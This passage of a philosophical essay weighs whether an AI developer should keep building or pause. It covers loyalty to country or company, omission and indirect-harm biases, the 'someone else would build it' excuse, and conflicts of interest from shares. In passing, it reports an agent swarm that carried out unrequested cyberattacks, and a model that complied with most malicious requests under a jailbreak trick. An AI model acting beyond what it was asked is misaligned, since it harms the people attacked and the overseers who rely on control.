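The dispute matters most for people who can stop a developer. A regulator who takes the quiet view might refuse to work on the system herself, but if she trusts the figures, the developer's constraint gives her no reason to order a pause. If she takes the robust view, the constraint does give her a reason. If ordering the pause would itself remove a protection, she also has to ask whether she would be doing harm by ordering it.

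## Weighing loyalty to one's own country or lab

A developer that accepts a constraint against causing a catastrophe treats a catastrophe it causes as worse than one a rival causes. But when the rival is foreign, many developers and officials would rather run the risk themselves than leave it to another country. Some of this preference rests on a forecast of what the rival would do, though it can look like partiality, which means favoring people or groups because of one's own connection to them.

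### Four claims about a foreign rival

Someone who says that a foreign rival must not build first may be making any of four claims.

- **Safety:** the rival is more likely to lose control of its system.
- **Use:** the rival would do worse things with a system that it did control.
- **Compatriots:** harm to people in one's own country counts for more than equal harm to foreigners.
- **Victory:** one's own side deserves to win.

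Someone in Kenya who accepted the same facts as the speaker would have reason to prefer the safer developer and the less oppressive user, but no reason to count an American death for more than a Chinese one or to want either country to win for its own sake. So only the claims about compatriots and victory are partial. Speakers can also test themselves by reversing the facts. If Chinese developers were safer and China's government would use AI better, an American who still wanted America to build first would be partial.

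The rival's chance of causing a catastrophe in the running example already includes how safe the rival is. If a developer raises that chance above 18% because the rival's safeguards are poor, and then also treats the rival's catastrophe as worse for the same reason, it counts the poor safeguards twice.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, offers some evidence for the safety claim. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In US government tests, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But those tests measured how easily a user can misuse a model, and a model that refuses malicious requests could still escape its developer's control. The swarm of agents that carried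 out unrequested cyberattacks in 2026 belonged to OpenAI, an American company.

The use claim concerns a danger that the example mostly leaves out. Anthropic argues that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and that powerful AI could remove this limit on their power. It cites the Chinese state's use of facial recognition and other surveillance in Xinjiang. If a government used AI to permanently disempower most of humanity, that would count as a catastrophe and belong in the rival's 18%, but lesser repression needs a separate estimate.

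Suppose such repression is a tenth as bad as a catastrophe, and the chance that the rival imposes it is 10% if the developer builds and 30% if it pauses. Repression then adds the equivalent of 1 point to building and 3 to pausing, so the totals become 16 and 21. But the developer's own side might also abuse a system it controlled. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) includes among the dangers of winning a "snap coup", in which whoever controls a superintelligence overrides a democracy's courts and elections. If building carries a 20% chance of an equally bad abuse at home, its total rises to 18, and the gap shrinks from five points to three. Machines that replace reluctant police officers would be as useful to an American autocrat as to a Chinese one, so the use claim depends on how well each country's institutions would resist such abuse.

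### Sorting what people have said

In November 2026 Amodei wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This is mainly a use claim. It is about a kind of government, so anyone who accepts it should also oppose an American dictatorship's project. Anthropic similarly says that it is concerned about authoritarian systems, not the Chinese people. But in his September essay Amodei wanted to slow down without sacrificing the United States' lead. The use claim alone doesn't explain why the leading democracy should be the United States, since a Canadian lead would do as well if Canada had the companies.

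Amodei's claim is also a weaker reason to build than it may seem. If Anthropic paused alone, other American companies would still be ahead of China's, so the pause wouldn't by itself let an authoritarian state build first. The claim is a stronger objection to a pause by the whole American industry, but only if the pause lasts long enough to use up the lead. In a policy paper, Anthropic estimated that lead at several months or more and hoped that tighter chip controls could extend it to 12 to 24 months.

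Other statements from the same company sound more partial to the United States. Testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said that AI companies have "a responsibility to put America's national security first". The woman in Kenya has no such responsibility. She might agree that a secure America makes the world safer, but that would be a different argument, and she would drop it if it stopped being true.

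The AI Futures Project's position starts from an aim that favors no country. Lifland wants nobody to develop AI that could threaten humanity's existence until people know how to build it safely. His plan to pause first and then negotiate serves that aim, partly by showing China that America is serious. If the plan failed, he would resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". Avoiding an American loss becomes a condition only at that point, and it must be supported by one of the four claims. He and Anthropic disagree largely about how to get an agreement. Anthropic expects talks to go best when America has a large lead, while Lifland expects an early pause to help.

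Another view is that it doesn't matter who builds a system that nobody can control. This follows from the "extinction doctrine", Amadori and colleagues' term for the view that humanity will probably lose control of superintelligence. They contrast it with the "dominance doctrine", the view that the first country to build superintelligence will keep control of it and gain overwhelming power over the rest. Both camps mostly agree that nobody could control a superintelligence built before researchers had solved the alignment problem, but they disagree about whether researchers will solve it in time.

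If every builder would certainly lose control of its AI, no builder would be safer than another, none could direct the AI to good or bad ends, and there would be no victory for any country to deserve. A patriot could therefore believe that the builder's nationality is irrelevant without being less loyal. This conclusion weakens if keeping control is unlikely rather than impossible. If an American project had an 80% chance of losing control and a Chinese project had a 90% chance, the difference would still matter a great deal.

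Donald Trump's statements in late 2026 mostly make the victory claim. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he wanted to keep America's lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins". A Chinese official could say the same about China. Trump also suggested that winning would help to deal with AI's risks, which might be a safety claim, but he gave no details. Two weeks later he rejected cooperation with China, saying that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He compared fears of AI to hoaxes, so he may not expect a catastrophe from either country, in which case he isn't ranking one above the other.

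Xi Jinping has not publicly claimed that an American catastrophe would be worse than a Chinese one. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary of the September summit, reports him saying that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", and that AI must stay under human control. The Kenyan could accept both points. But openness also serves the national interest of a country with fewer advanced chips, and China has criticized American export controls, as The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) notes. The test sorts the reasons people give, which may differ from their motives.

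In Shenzhen in November, Trump again warned that regulation could hold back innovation and Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent then said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Such a rule requires the same restraint from both countries, whichever one deserves to win, but it covers military decisions and doesn't limit how either country trains its models.

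National claims can also change the risks they describe. *Against racing to AGI* lists preventive war among the dangers of racing. A country that expects to be at the mercy of whoever builds AGI first has a reason to attack before then, especially if the leader can't credibly promise not to dominate it. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* accuses Amodei of ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive steps look aggressive to another and both end up less safe. The charge is too strong against his recent essays, which call for coordination with China. But they also call for keeping export controls, and China may pay more attention to those.

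Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject both the view that racing serves a nation's own interests and the separate view that it is morally right because the world would be better off if that nation won. If they are right, a country that races out of loyalty to its citizens could leave those citizens in more danger.

### The case for favoring compatriots

The philosopher Thomas Hurka argued in 1997 that citizens may favor one another, somewhat as parents may favor their children, because citizens share a history of doing good or suffering together. Citizens who have paid for one another's hospitals and defended one another's towns have such a history, even though most have never met. Hurka thought the bond was looser than a family's and so justified less partiality.

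People can share this kind of history across national borders. An American AI researcher may have done more good with colleagues in Beijing than with anyone in Nebraska. Hurka's account also can't support loyalty to a group for its part in doing evil.

Simon Keller, in a 2013 book on partiality, favors the view that our special reasons to care for particular people come from the value of those people, rather than from the value of a relationship that we should honor. The relationship explains why the reason applies to you in particular. A mother should care for her son because he matters, and the task falls to her because he is her son. On this view, a foreigner's life is worth exactly as much as a compatriot's, and the foreigner's own family and country have special reasons to protect it.

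Neither account shows that one's own country deserves to win the AI race. A father may pull his own daughter from a river first, but this gives him no reason to think she should win the school race. Shared history and personal value are reasons to protect people, and Americans could be safe even if another democracy built advanced AI first.

Partiality also has limits. Jeff McMahan has argued that a special relationship can do much to justify saving one's own people, but far less to justify killing innocent outsiders for their sake. A father with one dose of an antidote may give it to his daughter even if it could have saved two strangers, but he may not push a stranger's child in front of a car to stop it from hitting his daughter.

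This limit affects building and pausing differently. If pausing only allows harm, partiality might help justify the choice of whom to leave unprotected. Building risks doing harm, and a woman in Kenya whom the system might kill can fairly say that the developer's love of America is no reason to endanger her. The developer could answer that building lowers her risk too, from 18% to 15%, which may be a good reply but doesn't rely on partiality.

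### When extra weight changes the ranking

If both catastrophes kill everyone, giving extra weight to compatriots can't change which option is better. Suppose an American developer counts each American life five times. With about 340 million Americans in a world of eight billion people, the death of everyone then counts as 9.36 billion deaths, whether the developer's own system or a rival's causes it.

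| | Expected deaths, all lives equal | Expected deaths, American lives counted five times |
|---|---|---|
| Developer builds (15%) | 1.20 billion | 1.40 billion |
| Developer pauses (18%) | 1.44 billion | 1.68 billion |

The extra weight multiplies both rows by 1.17, so pausing remains 1.2 times as bad as building. Any other weight would also multiply both rows equally, so the break-even weight for a self-caused catastrophe stays at 1.3. Americans would die in an extinction caused by either country, so their deaths don't make one caused by China worse than one caused by the United States.

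Partiality can matter when a smaller catastrophe harms the two countries unequally. Suppose the developer and its rival each build a commercial AI system that helps run hospitals and power grids, mostly in its own country. If either system fails, it kills two million people in the country that built it and one million in the other. The probabilities are the same as in the standing example.

| | Expected deaths at home | Expected deaths in the rival's country | Total |
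|---|---|---|---|
| Developer builds | 250,000 | 200,000 | 450,000 |
| Developer pauses | 180,000 | 360,000 | 540,000 |

Building leads to fewer deaths in total than pausing, with 160,000 fewer abroad but 70,000 more at home. A developer that counts a compatriot's life more than about 2.3 times as heavily as a foreigner's should pause. In this case patriotism is a reason to pause, because the system most dangerous to the developer's own country is the one that developer is building.

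Military systems could reverse this. Suppose each country's system targets the other country, and a failure of either system would kill two million people in the country it targets and one million in the country that built it. Suppose also that a pause would persuade one rival to slow down, leaving a 14% chance of a rival's catastrophe instead of 18%.

| | Expected deaths at home | Expected deaths in the rival's country | Total |
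|---|---|---|---|
| Developer builds | 200,000 | 250,000 | 450,000 |
| Developer pauses | 280,000 | 140,000 | 420,000 |

In the military case, pausing leads to fewer deaths in total, but a developer that gives compatriots more than about 1.4 times the weight of foreigners would build. Building would save 80,000 people at home but lead to 110,000 more deaths abroad. McMahan's limit on national partiality applies here, because the developer's own system would cause most of the foreign deaths. It does not apply in the commercial case, where a developer that paused would only be failing to protect foreigners. Someone who accepts both national partiality and this limit could therefore let loyalty tip the decision towards pausing in the commercial case, but not towards building in the military one.

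### Loyalty to a company

A company has a weaker claim to loyalty than a country. The business ethicist Ronald Duska argued in 1985 that companies aren't proper objects of loyalty, because loyalty means making sacrifices without expecting a reward, while a company exists to make a profit and will dismiss people when that is profitable. His argument fits some AI developers less well. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose, and some of its staff joined for that purpose. But loyalty to the purpose gives them a reason to leave if the company betrays it, or to help a rival that serves it better.

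Hurka's account gives more support to loyalty between colleagues. People who have spent years making AI systems safer together have a shared history, which may give them reason to raise a worry privately before going to the press, or to defend a colleague against unfair criticism. But that history can't make a death caused by another lab's system worse than a death caused by their own lab's. Even if a company with 5,000 staff counted each of their lives a hundred times, this would add only 0.006% to the weight of everyone's death, and it would add the same amount whether the company built the system or left it to a rival.

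An employee who wants her own lab to win can test that wish by imagining a move to a competitor. If she would then want the competitor to build first, her view depends on who employs her, since her move wouldn't make either lab safer. If she would still favor her old lab, she probably has a reason about safety or use that an outsider could share. Amodei's claim about authoritarian states can't be that reason when both labs are in the same democracy.

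## Checking the judgment against known biases

Loyalty can distort a moral judgment, and so can other influences that are harder to notice. Philosophers test claims about doing and allowing harm against people's reactions to invented cases, but psychologists have found that these reactions also shift with details few people would defend as morally important.

### Harmful acts and harmful omissions

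In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) gave 57 students a story about John, a club tennis player about to face the professional Ivan Lendl in a final. John knows that Lendl is allergic to an ingredient in the house salad dressing. In one version he recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing when Lendl orders it. In both, Lendl gets a stomach ache and John wins. Thirty-seven students (65%) rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and only one rated it as more immoral. The result was similar (68%) for a story about a witness who either lies to the police or keeps quiet. Among students who saw a difference, the average gap was 28 points on a 100-point scale.

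The students may have thought a man who speaks up is more determined to do harm. In a second experiment, John is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it unprompted. This time, only 12 of the 35 people who thought John's or the witness's intentions were equal either way judged the act worse. The wording had also changed in other ways, so intention may not explain the whole drop.

The study's medical experiment comes closest to the choice between building and pausing. The 48 participants considered an infection with a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage, and a treatment that would remove that risk but had a 15% chance of causing the same damage. They rated both options as a doctor, as the patient and as a public health official. In 13% of comparisons they preferred to do nothing, although that was riskier. When the two figures were reversed, they preferred the treatment,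 which was now riskier, in only 2%. One person wrote that treating was slightly safer "but the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred".

In the running example, a developer that builds resembles the doctor who treats, because it replaces an 18% risk with a 15% one. Few people in the experiment accepted a higher risk just to avoid acting, so the preference for omissions seems fairly weak when the same person bears both risks. But unlike the patient, who had left the decision to the doctor, the public has not left this decision to an AI company.

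In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) asked 332 internet users to rate harmful conduct from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). In one story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man in front of a runaway boxcar, slowing it and saving five people. In the other story of the pair, Jeff declines to pull a lever that would stop the man from falling. People rated the act as less permissible than the omission in all six such pairs, by between 0.26 and 1.69 points. The effect size (the gap divided by the spread in people's answers) ranged from 0.13 to 0.84. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

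Another character, Frank, pushes the man off the bridge by hand. In the boxcar story, whether the killer touched the victim mattered more (an effect of 0.62) than whether he acted or stood by (0.34). Yet participants were fairly reluctant to defend physical contact as a moral reason. An AI company would never touch the people its system killed, so the lever is a better comparison for anyone who opposes building because it feels like pushing a man off a bridge.

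People could usually explain why they judged acts more harshly than omissions. For pairs like Evan and Jeff, 81% of explanations accounted for the person's own ratings, compared with 32% for pairs that differed in whether the harm was a means or a side effect. The preference for omissions is therefore probably not just a reflex, though some people may have found the principle only when asked for one.

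Jamison, Yay and Feldman, in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, replicated the bias in judgments of both morality and blame. Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 21 samples and found an average effect of 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. Some of their tests suggested that studies which found the bias were more likely to be published, so the true effect may be smaller. The effect was stronger for morality and blame than for decisions. If that holds for AI, the bias distorts how people blame a developer more than how the developer decides.

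It also matters which option feels like doing nothing. To an outsider, pausing does. Inside a company with customers and a training schedule, continuing to build may feel like doing nothing and stopping may feel drastic, in which case the same bias would favor building.

### Harm done through somebody else

In 2005 the drug company Merck sold two cancer drugs to a smaller firm, Ovation, which raised the price. Some patients' monthly costs went from $160 to $1,100. Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009), in *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, based an experiment with 150 people on the case. One group read that a company had raised the price of a pill from $3 to $9. Another read that it had sold the drug to a smaller company, which raised the price to $15. Participants rated how unethical the first company was on a ten-point scale. They gave it 6.85 for raising the price itself and 5.05 for selling the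 drug, an effect size of about 0.7, although the sale left patients paying more.

A third group saw both cases side by side and judged the sale worse. The same reversal appeared in stories about toxic waste (165 people) and air pollution (69 people).

The company might not have known what the buyer would do, which would be a fair reason for leniency. To test this, Paharia and colleagues kept the final price at $9 in all four versions and varied what the company knew and controlled. They asked 518 people to rate one version each and 43 others to rate all four together.

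| What the company did | Rated alone | Rated side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| Sold the drug to a firm that raised the price | 5.85 | 4.56 |
| Sold the drug knowing that the firm would raise the price | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| Hired the firm to sell the drug at the higher price | 6.62 | 5.76 |

People who saw a single version were lenient even when the smaller firm was only carrying out a contract, while people who could compare the versions were lenient only when it was unclear what the company knew. Mentioning a possible motive, such as avoiding bad press, also made people judge the sale more harshly.

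The sale is most like a developer licensing a powerful model to a less careful company, which people will probably judge too leniently if they consider it alone. A developer that pauses gives its rival nothing, but somebody else still stands between the developer and the harm, so some of the same leniency may carry over. The remedy is to compare the options directly, as in the table of 15% and 18%. Paharia and colleagues warn, however, that side-by-side comparison can lead people to overrate whatever is easy to compare. Here, they could give too much weight to the percentages and too little to the public's lack of consent, which is harder to compare.

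### When the excuse changes behavior

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) studied the replacement argument in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* by offering 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy mouse. Of those who decided alone, 46.0% took the money. Others decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the rest would do, and all eight mice died if even one person took the money. In these groups, 58.6% of people took it, and every mouse died. People took the money more often when they thought their own choice was less likely to matter.

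A second experiment, with 481 people, replaced the mouse with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. In some groups of eight, members decided one after another and could see what earlier members had done. Everyone in the groups and most of those who had decided alone then played a second round.

| Who was deciding | Took the money, first round | Took the money, second round |
|---|---|---|
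| People alone | 39.7% | Almost unchanged |
| Groups deciding at the same time | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| Groups deciding in sequence, all members | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| Groups deciding in sequence, first member only | 43.3% | 76.7% |

The excuse made no clear difference to people who went first in the first round. They took the money about as often as people who decided alone, perhaps because they hoped others would follow. Of the 30 who went first, 17 gave up the money, but only two of their groups ended up donating. After seeing that result, most first movers took the money. A company that pauses first is in a similar position, and a pause that nobody follows could make the next one less likely. The comparison is loose because a student giving up €10 has far less at stake than a company giving up its business.

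The excuse was true in the mouse experiment, because no single refusal would have saved a mouse. In the charity experiment, people overestimated their chance of making a difference, and so did 87 observers with nothing to gain, so people were not deceiving themselves about the others. But when enough people acted on the excuse, they made it true. In each experiment, about 18% of those certain that their choice would change nothing still turned down the money.

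Social norms may limit the use of the excuse that a competitor would make the deal anyway. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) studied people who could use this excuse. The 2017 working-paper version reported that people did not use it when a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral, but were more inclined to act selfishly when no such norm existed. The published version says only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

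But a norm doesn't always hold. In experimental markets where traders could exchange many units instead of one, moral restraint collapsed even though the trades violated the prevailing norm, mainly because traders thought others would trade anyway. Holzmann (2026) found that having an excuse also leads people to think selfish behavior is more common and more acceptable. An excuse can therefore weaken the norm that would otherwise have limited its effect.

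So it matters whether people in the AI industry regard building a dangerous system as wrong or as normal business. Scott Alexander thinks any norm against supporting AI companies has already collapsed. If he is right, developers will accept the argument that "a rival would build it anyway" more readily than the facts justify.

### What a bias can show about a moral claim

Spranca and colleagues call the preference for omissions a bias because they assume, following Bennett and the utilitarian Peter Singer, that acts and omissions with the same intentions and results are morally equal. They judge a choice by whether another choice would have led to a different outcome. Woollard rejects that view. She could accept every number in the tennis study and still conclude that 65% of the students were right. The experiments measure how many people draw a distinction and what affects them when they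 do, but not whether the distinction is sound.

A moral verdict that suits the person giving it deserves caution, because that person might have reached it whatever the facts were. An executive who concludes that the company should keep building has reached the profitable answer, and a campaigner who has warned about AI for years and concludes that the company should pause has reached the expected one. Either may be right, but the bias gives them a reason to recheck their premises, especially those that nobody else can check.

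Some of these biases favor building and others favor pausing. Omission bias usually counts against building, and leniency towards indirect harm makes it easier to leave the danger to a rival. The replacement excuse favors building, and so does financial interest for anyone whose income depends on building. Nobody can simply add up the biases and correct for the total, because the experiments measured them on different scales and in situations very unlike those at an AI company.

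### Company shares

Carlsmith's essay about joining Anthropic led to a long exchange about money. One critic argued that anyone hired to help judge whether Claude is safe should make sure they won't lose a fortune if they find that it isn't. An Anthropic employee who owns shares replied that the shares had never seemed to affect what the employee argued for inside the company, even for expensive proposals. Another reader objected that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed but thought colleagues' opinions, a secure and prestigious job and the appeal of being an insider were much stronger pressures than the shares.

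Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. Employees who put safety ahead of sales lose money, and could lose a great deal if the company dropped out of the race. The leaders have the most shares and the most influence over whether to drop out. He still planned to accept his shares for the time being and reconsider later. He wanted to give money away, help his family, fund his own projects and be free to change jobs. He said that some of these reasons were not altruistic.

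He also saw a problem with expecting only safety staff to refuse shares. Shares are a large part of their pay, so they would earn much less than colleagues who make the models more capable, and fewer talented people might choose safety work. A company could instead pay safety staff the same total in cash. They would then have less to gain from the company's growth, though they might still fear for their salaries if they caused trouble.

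Giving shares away only partly removes the financial bias. One employee had made a legally binding pledge to donate half of their shares, and Anthropic adds matching donations. That reduces the personal gain, but a donor who hopes to give as much as possible still has a reason to want the company to be worth more.

Owning shares can also make a warning more believable, because the owner would lose money if people acted on it. One participant thought this worked better with colleagues than with the public, since many outsiders assume companies talk about extinction to advertise how powerful their products are. Coxon's warning is harder to dismiss as advertising, because he gave up the shares he would have received if he had stayed at Anthropic.

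### Checks a reader can run

The easiest check is to call the developers A and B and ask someone who doesn't know which is which. If the answer changes once the real names are restored, the reader should be able to point to a fact about the companies that explains the change. Wording can also bias the judgment. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found that describing the same choice in positive or negative terms had a medium effect on moral judgments (0.50), or a small one (0.22) after correcting for publication bias. Risks of 15% and 18% can also be described as 85% and 82% chances of avoiding catastrophe. Someone who finds building clearly better under one description but barely better under the other has been influenced by the wording.

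Another check is to imagine that the developer stopped a year ago and must now decide whether to restart, with the same probabilities. Someone who would advise it not to restart, but would also advise a developer already building not to stop, may simply prefer whatever is already happening. Stopping does cause harm through layoffs and broken contracts, but that harm is small compared with three percentage points of risk to everyone.

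Another check is whether a rival could use the same argument. In the standing example, the developer puts its own risk at 10% and expects its presence to hold the rival's at 5%. The rival could say the same with the roles reversed. They can't both be right, because each puts the other's risk at 5% and its own at 10%. If each is right only about its own system, the total risk when both build is 20%, more than the 18% that would remain after a pause. To rely on the argument, a developer needs evidence that a rival couldn't also produce, such as outside evaluators' findings that the developer's systems are safer.

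Finally, people can decide in advance what evidence would change their minds. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, speaking only for himself, has said that he couldn't name a level of capability at which he would stop, but that he would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would ask what a pause could achieve, including whether it would win support for regulation or only ridicule. That is a sensible question, but a company under commercial pressure can easily conclude that a pause would achieve nothing.

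The developer in the standing example could commit in advance to pausing if outside evaluators put its own system's risk above 13%, or if they found that a pause would leave rivals' risk below 15%. At either limit, building no longer has the lower total risk. The evaluators should own no shares in the company and should be able to object publicly if it changes the limits, as Anthropic did when it replaced its early promise to pause. Supporters of a pause can likewise state in advance how low the developer's own risk would have to be for them to accept building. Someone who would object as strongly at 0.1% as at 10% is relying on an absolute rule, so better forecasts won't settle the disagreement.
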